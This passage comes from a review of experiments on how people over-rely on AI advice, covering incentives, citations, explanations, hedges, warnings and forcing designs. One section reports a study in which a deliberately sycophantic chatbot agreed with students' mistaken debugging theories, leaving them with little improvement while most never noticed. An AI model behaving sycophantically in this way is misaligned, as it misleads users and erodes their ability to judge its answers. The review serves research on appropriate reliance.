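Two more experiments tested what strengthens or weakens the effect. In Study 2, about half of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds for each problem. In Study 3, about half of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a ticket for a $20 lottery for each right answer, and learned immediately whether each answer was right.

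| Condition | Followed right advice | Followed wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Study 2, no time limit | 80.3% | 74.6% |
| Study 2, 30 seconds | 67.4% | 72.3% |
| Study 3, no rewards or feedback | 87.6% | 80.0% |
| Study 3, rewards and feedback | 92.2% | 57.7% |

Time pressure lowered accuracy with and without AI, but it did not clearly change how selective people were about the advice. Rewards and feedback made people more selective. They followed more of the right advice and much less of the wrong advice, so they had not simply become more suspicious of all advice. Sensitivity (*d′*), calculated from these averages, rose from about 0.3 to 1.2.

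Shaw and Nave always combined rewards with feedback, so their results don't show which of the two helped. The feedback may have mattered more, since it showed people that the chatbot made mistakes, which participants in the film experiments never found out. The task may matter too, because a reason to think harder can help people work out the price of a ball, but not the colour of a uniform in a film they have forgotten.

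People also differed in how readily they followed wrong advice. In Study 1, people whose trust scores were one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following it, which is some evidence that trust questionnaires can predict over-reliance. People who scored one standard deviation higher on a short reasoning test had about a quarter of the odds of following wrong advice.

### When following the AI is reasonable

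Like Fok and Weld, Shaw and Nave accept that following a more accurate system can be the best policy, even if it sometimes leads to a mistake. Their own results show how little accuracy an AI needs. If it is right on a share *a* of the problems, and people open the chat and follow it as often as they did in Study 1, they will solve

$$71.0a + 31.5(1 - a) = 31.5 + 39.5a$$

per cent of the problems. That exceeds the 45.8% they solved without AI as soon as *a* is above about 0.36. The chatbot was right about half the time, so on average it helped. In the groups without time limits or rewards in Studies 2 and 3, people solved 51.9% and 49.6% of problems with AI available, compared with 46.9% and 42.4% on the one problem for which they had no AI. With rewards and feedback, this advantage disappeared (63.3% against 64.2%), because people had become much better at solving the problems alone.

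A similar defence applies to the participants in the film experiments. Nobody told them the model would fail on these questions. If they expected it to be right more than half the time, answering was the better choice even with money at stake. Someone used to a model as accurate as Claude Fable 5.2 could reasonably expect that.

This defence depends on the user's estimate of how accurate the AI is on that kind of question, and participants in the film experiments had no good basis for an estimate. Users who overestimate the AI's accuracy also see less reason to check its answers. The defence covers only the general decision to follow the AI. Someone who half remembers red and white shirts has evidence about that particular question, and should give it some weight when the AI's answer is yellow.

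### Missing steps are harder to notice

An answer can also mislead by leaving something out, which gives users no false statement to catch. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI*, Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch (2025) asked people to plan four events: a staff retreat, a recruitment event, a camping trip and a dinner party. The advice came from GPT-4, but the researchers had secretly deleted an important step from each plan. They warned participants that AI systems can make mistakes and offered $10 for the most complete plan for each event.

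In the first experiment, 200 people could choose to see the advice, and they did so 81% of the time. Plans written with the advice covered 55% of the steps in a model answer, compared with 27% for plans written without it. But only 15% of plans written with the advice included the deleted step, compared with 30% of plans written without it. More than half of the plans written with the advice were very similar to the AI's text (above 0.8 on a scale where 1 is the closest match).

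People who turn down advice may be better planners, so in the second experiment the researchers randomly assigned 300 people to receive advice or not. They also deleted three steps from each plan instead of one. The pattern was the same but weaker. People with advice covered more of the model answer (55.5% against 43.5%) but fewer of the deleted steps (17.9% against 24.7%). The advice improved the plans overall but made people less likely to think of the steps it left out.

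Colombatto and colleagues interpret the missing steps as a failure to check the output thoroughly. However, they didn't observe whether people checked it, and someone could have read the advice carefully without noticing a gap. Even without advice, people missed about three-quarters of the deleted steps.

In both experiments, seeing the advice raised people's confidence in the AI's information. The evidence that it raised their confidence in themselves is much weaker. In the first experiment, self-confidence rose most among people who declined the advice. The paper reports that advice boosted self-confidence in the second experiment, but it found no overall difference between the groups (p = 0.999). It bases the claim on ratings from before and after the task, which were slightly less closely linked among people who saw advice (p = 0.042). Seeing advice also had no clear effect on people's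 confidence when they later planned an event without it.

### When the chatbot agrees with the user's mistake

Sometimes the mistake starts with the user. Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. *Invisible Saboteurs* (Bo, Kazemitabaar et al., 2025) studied its effect on 24 undergraduates who knew the basics of machine learning. Each student tried to fix two programs that trained prediction models. Each program contained four planted errors. The students had help from a sycophantic chatbot on one program and from a chatbot that was more likely to correct them on the other.

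Students achieved on average 49% of the possible improvement with the corrective chatbot and 5% with the sycophantic one, a result not clearly different from zero. They brought misconceptions to both chatbots about equally often and relied on both about equally often, but they spent 47% of their working time over-relying on the sycophantic chatbot and 3% over-relying on the corrective one.

Afterwards, 17 of the 24 students (71%) failed to recognise the sycophancy. Twelve had noticed no difference between the chatbots, and five had noticed one but put it down to things like tone or formatting. Their ratings of the two chatbots' helpfulness and reliability did not clearly differ. But they gave lower ratings to the improvement they had made with the sycophantic chatbot, so they did sense that the results were worse. The program displayed performance scores, so students could see that a model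 was still poor, but they couldn't see from the scores which piece of advice was wrong, and some blamed their own questions.

Corrections did not always help either. One student dismissed an accurate one and gave the chatbot a low reliability rating because of it.

The effect of sycophancy is probably smaller in ordinary use than in this experiment. Bo and colleagues encouraged students to state their own theories, which gave the sycophantic chatbot more mistakes to agree with. Both chatbots also received a list of the student's likely misconceptions, which made the corrective one better than an ordinary chatbot at correcting them. Students spent only about 15 minutes with each chatbot and might have noticed more with longer use.

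Users can also do badly with a model that can give the right answer. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 members of the British public descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. Tested alone, the language models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than a control group that used any source they liked. Many users left out symptoms needed for a diagnosis. In other conversations the model mentioned a relevant condition, but the user left it out of the final answer. A layperson given several plausible diagnoses still has to choose between them.

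### Knowledge, effort or a lower threshold?

As an explanation, lack of knowledge fits the machine-learning students best. They put similar effort into seeking help from both chatbots, yet most couldn't tell which one was misleading them. Lack of knowledge probably also explains part of the gap in the medical trial, but it can't explain why people with wrong advice did worse than people with no advice on the film questions and the reasoning problems. Wrong advice led many people to give up answers they could have worked out or remembered, as the results of similar people without AI show. Shaw and Nave also found that people who rejected the chatbot's wrong answer solved the problem themselves about three times out of four, though these people may have been better reasoners.

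The best evidence for lack of effort comes from the film experiments, in which people with AI gave more right answers when they were paid for accuracy. Caution can't explain this, because it would only have led them to say "I don't know" more often. They must have tried harder to remember, trusted their own memory over the advice or looked the answer up elsewhere, which Marcoccia and colleagues did not record. They were still much less accurate than people without AI. Larger payments might have closed the gap, or some people may have believed the advice so firmly that they saw no reason to make an effort.

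Only the film experiments measured whether people declined to answer, so only they can provide evidence of a lower threshold for answering. Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer makes people willing to commit themselves with less certainty. But a simpler explanation, that the advice just makes people more confident, fits their results equally well. For example, someone who always answers when she is more than 50% sure will stop saying "I don't know" if advice raises her confidence from 30% to 76%, even though her threshold hasn't changed.

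To separate the two, researchers could compare questions on which people with and without AI felt equally sure. If those with AI still declined less often, their threshold for answering would be lower. Study 2 recorded confidence and answers for every question, and its data are public, so a first attempt wouldn't require a new experiment.

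## Do sources, explanations and stated uncertainty help?

A chatbot that gives the applicant the date of 15 March could also give a reason for it, a link to the notice or a warning that it isn't sure. Any of these cues might make her more or less willing to plan around the date. A cue may change how many answers people accept without helping them tell right answers from wrong ones, so the most informative experiments report its effects on right and wrong answers separately.

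### Explanations and sources in the same experiment

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) first watched 16 people think aloud as they used ChatGPT to answer three questions each, such as whether it is illegal to collect rainwater in Colorado. Participants agreed with ChatGPT's first answer in 33 of the 34 cases where it was right and in nine of the 13 where it was wrong. They were about as confident when they agreed with a wrong answer (6.15 out of 7) as when they agreed with a right one (5.97).

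Participants then tried the same questions again with suggested follow-up messages, such as "Explain how confident you are in the answer". They gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases, but their confidence rose in 19 and fell in eight. Checking sources seemed more useful. Across both rounds, participants reached a right answer 11 times after ChatGPT had given a wrong one, and in seven of those cases they had checked sources.

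Sixteen people are too few to measure such effects, so Kim and colleagues ran an experiment with 308. Participants answered eight factual questions with the help of "Theta", a fictional AI whose answers the researchers prepared using ChatGPT and the search tool Perplexity. Half of the answers were wrong, half included a one-paragraph explanation, and half included three links. Each participant saw all eight combinations of these features once.

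| What the reply contained | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers. Sources without an explanation lowered agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points and raised agreement with right ones somewhat. That increase could be due to chance, but sources clearly affected agreement with right and wrong answers differently (p = 0.002).

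Sensitivity (*d′*), calculated from these averages, was −0.33 for answers alone, −0.17 with explanations, 0.15 with sources and 0.10 with both. The negative values mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions most people get wrong, such as whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil (about half do). Sources improved people's judgement from worse than guessing to only slightly better than guessing.

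The best version also depends on how often the AI is right. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate Theta, they would get this share of the questions right:

| What the reply contained | Theta right half the time | Theta right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 44.5% | 62.7% |
| Answer and explanation | 47.7% | 72.1% |
| Answer and sources | 52.6% | 69.2% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 51.5% | 74.2% |

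With the unreliable AI, sources alone work best. With the reliable one, explanations alone work better than sources alone, because people's main mistake is rejecting right answers. None of the versions comes close to the 90% people would score by always agreeing with it. People would probably trust a better AI more, though, so the right-hand column is only a rough guide.

### What people did with the sources

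Participants opened at least one source in 26% of the cases where they could. Of the 308 participants, 45 did so every time and 189 never did, so the links gave those 189 little direct protection. *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026) likewise found that some people always check a chatbot's answers and others never do, and that differences between users drive the decision.

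When Theta was wrong, people who opened a source gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them and 19.5% when there were no sources. Some of this difference may be because careful people open more links. People who opened a source still followed the wrong answer 63% of the time, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

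Some participants also treated the presence or absence of links as evidence in itself. Twenty-nine wrote that they had disagreed with Theta because it gave no sources. In this experiment, right and wrong answers were equally likely to have links, so links could not help participants tell them apart, and rejecting answers without links would have meant rejecting right ones too.

An explanation may also make people less likely to look at the evidence. In Kim and colleagues' experiment, participants opened sources slightly less often when there was an explanation, though the difference was not statistically clear. Warren and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, found the same tendency among non-experts judging claims with an AI's help. Participants could easily inspect the evidence behind the AI's verdict and did so in every condition, but they used it less often when they also had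 a written explanation. They went back to it when the explanation seemed insufficient or flawed. Checking the evidence only in those cases saves effort, but it doesn't catch wrong explanations that look sound.

### Explanations that contradict themselves

Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers in the Theta experiment contradicted themselves. One said that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs, then gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs. People agreed with the wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% when it was consistent.

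The contradictions seem to have helped, but seven in ten people still accepted an answer that its own explanation disproved. The comparison is also weaker than those for sources and explanations, because Kim and colleagues did not assign the contradictions at random. The contradictions occurred naturally on three questions, and people might have doubted those answers more anyway.

Si and others found the same pattern in a small 2023 fact-checking study, cited by Kim and colleagues, with 16 people per condition. Explanations written by a language model made people rely on the model more, including when it was wrong, and contradictions could reduce this over-reliance. If newer models contradict themselves less, users will see this clue less often, even where the answers are still wrong.

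### Citations that signal support and citations that supply it

A citation supports a claim if the cited source backs it up. Citations can also make an answer look supported just by being there, since links suggest that somebody could check it. Two experiments tried to measure this second effect by giving people citations that were useless as evidence.

*Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025) had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Participants saw no citations, one or five, depending on their group. The researchers secretly replaced some participants' citations with links from other people's questions. Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so showing five citations rather than one made no clear difference.

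Ding and colleagues' results give little support for their conclusion that citations raised trust even when they were random. In the regression in the supplement to *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, relevant citations added 0.39 points and random ones added 0.27 points less, or about 0.13 points compared with no citations. Based on the spread of the ratings, the margin of error for that 0.13 is roughly 0.2. The true margin is wider, because the regression treats ten ratings from one person as if they came from ten people. The effect of relevant citations is also less certain than it looks for the same reason.

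The researchers also recorded whether people checked the citations, which they defined as hovering the mouse over one to display its web address. People did this for 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), and those who checked more tended to trust the answers less. They may have checked because they already had doubts, or begun to doubt the answers because of what they saw. When people hovered over a random citation, their average trust in the answer was 7.55, not clearly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations. Their trust in the chatbot's later answers did not clearly fall either.

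*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested a much larger sample of 4,927 US adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI search to nine questions on subjects such as gun control and vaccines, and rated how accurate, believable, unbiased, complete and trustworthy each answer was on a scale from 1 to 7. References raised the average rating by 0.09 points. When the researchers replaced one reference in an answer with a broken or irrelevant link, the rating fell by 0.02 points, which could easily be due to chance.

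This is better evidence that people respond to the look of a citation, but the effect is small. Only one link in each altered answer was bad, so anyone who didn't try that link could not have known it was bad. In the same experiment, a made-up statement about how many users had found such answers helpful had a larger effect. The researchers drew the percentages at random, yet ratings were 0.21 points lower when the percentage was low (5 to 35) than when it was high (65 to 95).

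References raised people's trust even in a Google answer that happened to be wrong. The question was about government policy to fight inflation, but the answer recommended measures against deflation, such as cutting taxes, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation".

### Why sources reduced reliance but raised trust

In Kim and colleagues' experiment, sources made people less likely to agree with wrong answers, while Li and Aral warn that references create trust even when they are worthless. These findings seem to conflict in large part because the studies measured different things. Kim and colleagues also asked participants to rate how well each reply justified its answer. For wrong answers without explanations, adding sources raised this rating from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7 but lowered agreement from 78.2% to 68.2%. People followed these answers less even though they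 thought them better supported, so ratings alone would have made the sources look harmful.

The quality of the sources also differed. Theta's wrong answers came with mostly accurate sources, so a reader could discover the mistake by opening them. Li and Aral put bad links into answers they had not chosen for being wrong, and participants never had to decide anything based on an answer. Neither experiment tested a wrong answer with a source that appears to confirm it, such as an old forum post repeating the 15 March date. Opening that source would probably make the applicant more confident in the wrong date.

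### Full text, passages or a model's explanation

In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons and colleagues compared three forms of support for checking AI answers. They asked 162 people to check details that an AI had extracted from science articles about threatened animals, such as where a study took place or what it found. About 30% of the details were planted errors. One group could read the full article, another saw the three paragraphs whose wording best matched the answer, and a third saw an explanation written by a language model. The researchers replaced participants who hardly used the support, so the results show how well each form works once people look at it.

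| | Full article | Three passages | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 45.8 seconds | 33.0 seconds | 25.4 seconds |
| Judgements that were correct | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Wrong answers accepted | about 26% | about 19% | about 60% |
| Right answers rejected | about 9% | about 16% | about 2% |

The last two rows are estimates, calculated from the accuracy and acceptance figures by assuming that exactly 30% of the answers were wrong. They show why overall accuracy can mislead. People with the model's explanation accepted more than twice as many wrong answers as people with the article, but they rejected hardly any right answers, so overall accuracy did not clearly differ between the groups.

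People in the three groups were almost equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their sensitivity, estimated from the same figures, was about 2.0 with the full article, 1.9 with the passages and 1.8 with the explanation. The explanation mainly made people more willing to accept answers, whether right or wrong, while the passages made them less willing. The best form therefore depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Someone compiling data for a medical review might prefer the passages, because missing an error could do more harm than rechecking a right answer.

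People given the model's explanation also put more trust in the AI that had extracted the details (5.4 out of 7, compared with 4.1 among people given the article and 4.3 among those given the passages). The explanation raised trust in the answers it accompanied, but people trusted the explanation itself no more than the other groups trusted the article or passages.

The instructions may have contributed to this. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but Irons and colleagues had told the model to justify the answer. The model sometimes flagged a wrong answer anyway, so participants may have caught some errors only because it had flagged them. The result shows a danger of one-sided explanations more than of explanations in general. The researchers cite fact-checking studies in which showing people a model's arguments both for and against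 a claim showed promise, though this may not eliminate over-reliance.

The form of support made no clear difference to accuracy for single facts, such as a location, but people were more accurate with the full article than with the model's explanation for lists and summaries. If this carries over to deadlines, the applicant would do about as well with the right paragraph of the notice as with the whole document. She would have more reason to read the whole notice if she asked for a summary of the entry requirements.

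A search tool that retrieves passages may pick those that match the wording of an answer and leave out one that changes its meaning, such as one giving an earlier deadline for overseas applicants. The experiment hardly tested this weakness. In earlier work that Irons and colleagues cite, people given passages worked faster than people searching the full text but missed more of the relevant information.

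### Friendly chatbots and verification buttons

A chatbot's manner is also a cue, though a friendly tone doesn't indicate whether the answer is right. In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar (2026) tested this cue with 477 people who believed they were trying out a new health assistant. Each participant picked a question from a list and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. In one example, the chatbot stated that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy (McVerry, 2026, *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, Penn State University's account of the study).

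People found the false information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. Liao and Sundar attribute this to users being less likely to apply the "negative machine heuristic" to a chatbot that talks like a person. This heuristic is the assumption that machines are mechanical, can't make subjective judgements and don't recognise emotions. Yazan and colleagues similarly found that warmth made people agree more often with incorrect answers, even though they had fact-checking tools. Agreeing with a wrong answer is closer to over-reliance than rating it as credible, so their result strengthens the case against an overly friendly manner.

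Liao and Sundar also varied whether participants got a warning or a way to check the information. Some saw only a small icon warning that the information might be incorrect, some could press a button to check whether evidence backed it, some had to press the button before continuing, and some had neither. According to McVerry, nearly half of the people with the optional button used it. Trust fell only among people who pressed a button, not among those who saw only the warning icon.

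People who chose to press the optional button may have been more doubtful to begin with. The group that had to press it was randomly assigned, so it provides a fairer test of checking. But because the chatbot always gave false information, the experiment can't show whether checking would also restore trust in a correct answer that someone had doubted, or whether it would make people distrust every answer.

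The rates of checking in these studies vary widely:

| Study | What counted as checking | How often it happened |
|---|---|---|
| Ding and colleagues | Hovering over a citation | 9.8% of answers with citations |
| Kim and colleagues, online experiment | Opening a source | 25.8% of answers with sources |
| Kim and colleagues, think-aloud study | Looking at sources | 63.8% of cases with sources |
| Liao and Sundar | Pressing an optional button | Nearly half of participants |

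Effort alone can't explain the different rates of checking, because hovering over a citation takes the least effort and happened least often. The task probably matters more. Ding and colleagues' participants only had to say how much they trusted answers to their own questions, some of which they may have been able to answer already. Participants in Kim and colleagues' online experiment had to give an answer that could be wrong, and in the think-aloud study a researcher was watching. The rates also measure different things. If half the participants press a button once, that doesn't mean they would check half the answers they receive.

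### When the AI says it is unsure

Sources and explanations give users more to read. A chatbot can instead use colours or words to show users how much confidence to place in an answer.

In Li and Aral's experiment, 817 people saw AI search answers with coloured highlighting. Green meant that Google had found similar content elsewhere, and orange meant that it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. The researchers added the colours by hand rather than basing them on the model's own confidence estimates. Highlighting lowered trust by an average of 0.16 points out of 7. Trust was 0.34 points lower when an answer had only orange highlights than when it had both colours.

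In Li and Aral's experiment, highlighting seems to have lowered trust mainly when it was all orange, marking low confidence. If participants saw about as many orange-only answers as answers mixing orange and green, the reported figures imply that orange alone lowered trust by about 0.33 points and the mixture hardly changed it. Li and Aral conclude that highlighting lowers trust whether the AI's confidence is high or low, but nobody saw green alone, so the experiment can't show how a sign of high confidence affects trust by itself.

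A designer would want lower trust if the orange passages really are doubtful. However, participants rated whole answers, so the ratings don't show whether they doubted the orange passages in particular. They also spent about five seconds less on each answer than people who saw no highlighting, so the colours don't seem to have prompted closer reading. These answers also contained no links for checking them.

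Expressing uncertainty in words has also had mixed results. In a 2024 experiment by Kim and others, cited by Irons and colleagues, first-person hedges such as "I'm not sure, but..." lowered people's trust in the AI and increased their accuracy. Kim and colleagues reviewed several such studies and concluded that only some ways of expressing uncertainty help people rely on AI appropriately. Higher accuracy alone doesn't prove that a hedge improved people's judgement, because when an AI is often wrong, people can also score higher by indiscriminately rejecting more of its answers.

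A hedge can improve judgement only if the AI uses it more often when it is wrong. Let *e* be the share of answers that are wrong, *h*<sub>w</sub> the share of wrong answers that carry a hedge and *h*<sub>r</sub> the share of right answers that do. The chance that a hedged answer is wrong is

$$\frac{e \times h_w}{e \times h_w + (1 - e) \times h_r}$$

Suppose that 1% of a chatbot's answers are wrong:

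| When the chatbot hedges | Hedged answers that are wrong | Other answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 1% | (none without a hedge) |
| On half of the wrong answers and half of the right ones | 1% | 1% |
| On half of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones | 9.2% | 0.5% |

In the first two rows, the user learns nothing about a particular answer from the hedge, and hedging every time amounts to a general warning. In the last row, wording matches accuracy well enough to be useful. The user in the earlier example has a one-minute check that finds 80% of errors, and she loses an hour to each error she misses. Without hedges, she would not check this chatbot, and 1% of the answers she uses would be wrong. With the well-placed hedges, a check saves her an average of 4.4 minutes on a hedged answer and a quarter of a minute on any other, so she should check only the hedged answers,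 about one in 18. The share of wrong answers she uses then falls to 0.6%.

The chatbot would have stated most of the remaining errors without a hedge. If the applicant's deadline were one of these unhedged errors, she would have less reason to check it than if the chatbot never hedged.

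## Do warnings, friction and training reduce over-reliance?

A provider can cheaply add a warning that its chatbot makes mistakes. It could also ask the applicant to guess the deadline before she sees the chatbot's answer, or teach her which kinds of question the chatbot tends to get wrong. Any of these measures might stop her from accepting the wrong deadline of 15 March. But if a measure would also stop her from accepting a correct date, it has made her more suspicious without improving her judgement.

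### Three interventions in one experiment

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, a separate study from the one on sycophancy, compared three interventions in an online experiment with 400 people. Participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the US law-school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two photographed jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers had prepared the advice so that good and bad advice were about equally common. A control group saw ordinary advice, and the other groups saw one of these versions:

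- The disclaimer version ended with a reminder to verify the information. Bo and colleagues included it partly because a similar message had reduced over-reliance in a classroom.
- The highlighted version marked words in red if the model had given them less than about a 37% chance of coming next, and in pink if the chance was below about 61%.
- The implicit version argued for an LSAT option without naming it, or explained how to estimate the contents of a jar but left out the final calculation.

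The table covers only cases where the advice differed from the participant's first answer. Advice counts as helpful if following it would have improved that answer. For the jars, participants followed the advice if they moved their answer more than halfway towards the suggested number. Sensitivity (*d′*) is calculated from the published shares.

| | Control | Disclaimer | Highlighting | Implicit answer |
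|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSAT: followed helpful advice | 66% | 71% | 52% | 58% |
| LSAT: followed unhelpful advice | 56% | 44% | 38% | 37% |
| LSAT: sensitivity | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.53 |
| Jars: followed helpful advice | 80% | 74% | 80% | 45% |
| Jars: followed unhelpful advice | 61% | 53% | 58% | 45% |
| Jars: sensitivity | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.00 |

On the LSAT questions, all three groups followed unhelpful advice less often than the control group, though the result for the disclaimer was borderline (p = 0.05). The highlighting group also seemed to follow helpful advice less often, although that drop could be due to chance. If these rates are accurate, people with highlighting made the right choice about the advice in 57% of disagreements when half of the advice was helpful, compared with 55% in the control group. If nine-tenths of the advice had been helpful, they would have made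 the right choice in 53% of disagreements, compared with 64% in the control group, so highlighting would have done harm even though it still reduced over-reliance.

The disclaimer did best on the LSAT. Bo and colleagues' main measure is the share of helpful advice that people followed divided by the share of unhelpful advice they followed. The disclaimer raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 (p = 0.04). The ratio can rise just because people become more cautious. In the earlier signal-detection example, the warning would raise it from 1.5 to 2.1 without changing the user's sensitivity. Greater caution doesn't explain the result here, because people who saw the disclaimer followed slightly more of the helpful advice. But this was the only clear improvement among 12 comparisons of the ratio, so it may have been luck. The disclaimer made no clear difference to the ratio for the jars.

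None of the interventions clearly improved the accuracy of final answers. One reason may be that some over-reliance on the LSAT questions did not lower accuracy. Only 36% of first answers were right, and Bo and colleagues counted switching from one wrong answer to another as over-reliance.

The implicit answer worked worst for the jars, where people followed helpful and unhelpful advice equally often. Even when any movement towards the advice counted as following it, they followed only 67% of the helpful advice, compared with 91% in the control group. They had to finish a calculation to use the advice, and many may have decided it wasn't worth the effort.

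### What happened to confidence

On the LSAT questions, people's confidence rose more after they followed bad advice or rejected good advice than after they chose correctly (p = 0.02 across all groups), the opposite of what good judgement should produce. Within individual groups, this difference was statistically clear only with highlighting. The disclaimer again did better, as people in that group who followed the advice gained less confidence when it was wrong than when it was right.

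Highlighting was also the only intervention that lowered people's ratings of the advice's accuracy and of how much confidence it gave them. Part of the problem may be that the colours don't distinguish uncertainty about wording from uncertainty about facts. For example, "about" and "roughly" can be equally likely as a model's next word even when the number that follows is almost certain.

The disclaimer had little chance to work as intended in this experiment, because it reminded people to verify the advice after Bo and colleagues had asked them not to consult outside sources. At most, it could make them think again, which may help more with an LSAT question than with estimating the number of beans in a jar, where many of the beans are hidden.

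### "ChatGPT can make mistakes"

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, tested the short warning that ChatGPT displays. They gave 186 fourth-year medical students three cases, each with two possible diagnoses. For each case, students chose a diagnosis, then read an explanation, attributed to ChatGPT, of why the other was correct. Half also saw a prominent warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes. Students changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time with the warning and 15.3% without it.

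The title claims more than this result can support. Students rarely followed the advice even without a warning, so a warning had little reliance to reduce. The estimate is also imprecise. The confidence interval for the odds ratio (0.46 to 2.59) is compatible with the warning cutting the rate of changed diagnoses to about 8% or doubling it to about 32%. More importantly, Kıyak and colleagues deliberately included signs of both diagnoses in the cases, so changing a diagnosis was neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. The trial therefore can't show whether the warning affected over-reliance. Among students who kept their diagnosis, those who had seen the warning explained their disagreement somewhat more often (60% against 51%, p = 0.059), which may mean that it prompted some thought.

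*Countering AI-generated misinformation with pre-emptive source discreditation and debunking* (Spearing, Gile and colleagues, 2025) tested the same wording on a misleading article that ChatGPT wrote in favour of trickle-down economics, the theory that tax cuts for companies and the rich benefit everyone. In the first experiment, 603 US adults read either this article or an unrelated one. Some of those who read the misleading article saw the short warning after it. Others first read a 174-word passage on why AI can produce biased or false information. Participants then rated their agreement with seven statements about trickle-down economics and their trust in AI-generated information.

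The longer passage lowered people's trust in AI, but not the article's influence on their views. The short warning had no clear effect on either. A second experiment, with 620 people, included a correction that said fact-checkers had found some of the article's arguments misleading and summarised criticisms of the theory. The correction reduced the article's influence. A longer passage about AI's limits again lowered trust in AI without clearly reducing the article's influence. When people read both the passage and the correction, the article had no measurable influence.

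The evidence that specific corrections work and general warnings don't is weaker than it looks. In the second experiment, the effect of the correction (0.36 standard deviations) was not clearly different from that of the passage about AI (0.25). Spearing and colleagues suggest that people who distrusted AI still lacked the knowledge to see what was wrong with the arguments. No group read an accurate AI-written article on the subject, so the experiments can't show whether the measures would also have made people doubt true claims.

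A warning may work better when people can see the error for themselves. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, asked people to diagnose an invented disease by judging whether a tissue image had more dark or more light cells. They were given suggestions by a simulated AI, which did not generate text and made systematic mistakes. In the first experiment, with 175 students, those told the AI was wrong 20% of the time followed fewer wrong suggestions than those told it was right 80% of the time, though both statements mean the same thing.

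In a second experiment, a general warning about errors and bias made people less likely to pick up the AI's bias and repeat it later when working alone. In a third, people who worked without AI from the start made fewer errors than people who had the AI's help, including those who had been warned. People could do Vicente and Matute's task well unaided, so these results aren't evidence that a warning would protect someone who needs the AI's answer.

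Blanchard and colleagues conclude from their review that general warnings have the weakest and most mixed effects of the measures they considered. They also point out that an organisation may post a disclaimer about a chatbot while promoting it as reliable. If a university advertises its chatbot as a source of official information, applicants have some reason to ignore a line below the answer saying that the chatbot makes mistakes.

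### Making people think before they accept

A cognitive forcing function interrupts quick, habitual decisions and makes people think. Doctors use checklists and planned pauses before a diagnosis for this purpose. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied the idea to AI advice. In the study, 199 participants looked at photographs of meals and chose which ingredient to replace, and what to replace it with, to reduce the carbohydrates. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove in 75% of meals.

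Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to ask for them, answer alone first, or wait 30 seconds. Buçinca and colleagues combined these three forcing designs in their main analysis:

| Choosing which ingredient to remove | No AI | Immediate advice | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Correct when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
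| Followed the AI when it was wrong | | 64% | 48% |

The forcing designs reduced over-reliance, but people using them still did much worse than people without AI on meals where the AI was wrong. Their overall accuracy was also about the same as with immediate advice. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people with forcing chose correctly about 67% of the time, compared with 72% for people given immediate advice. They still seemed somewhat better at telling good advice from bad, as sensitivity rose from about 0.2 to 0.5. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people behaved the same way, those with forcing would choose correctly slightly less often overall, about 63% of the time compared with 66%.

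Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex than immediate advice (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Average trust and willingness to use the system were only slightly lower with forcing, and those differences could be due to chance. Across designs, people who trusted the AI more or liked the system better tended to do worse when the AI was wrong. A company that chose designs by user ratings alone might therefore drop the ones that protect users best.

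Forcing may also help some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, people who enjoy effortful thinking chose both the right ingredient to remove and the best replacement 11% of the time with forcing, up from 2%. Among people who enjoy such thinking less, the rise from 3% to 6% could be due to chance. Both groups improved by similar amounts on the simpler choice of what to remove. In another study, cited by *AI Watchdog* (2026), 373 participants made psychiatric violence-risk decisions, and three forcing interventions did not reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among people who enjoy effortful thinking less.

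### Forcing with generative AI

In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer AI output. Their 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks. Errors in the plans carried over into the drafts. For example, the plan for tidying up council meeting minutes lacked an essential step.

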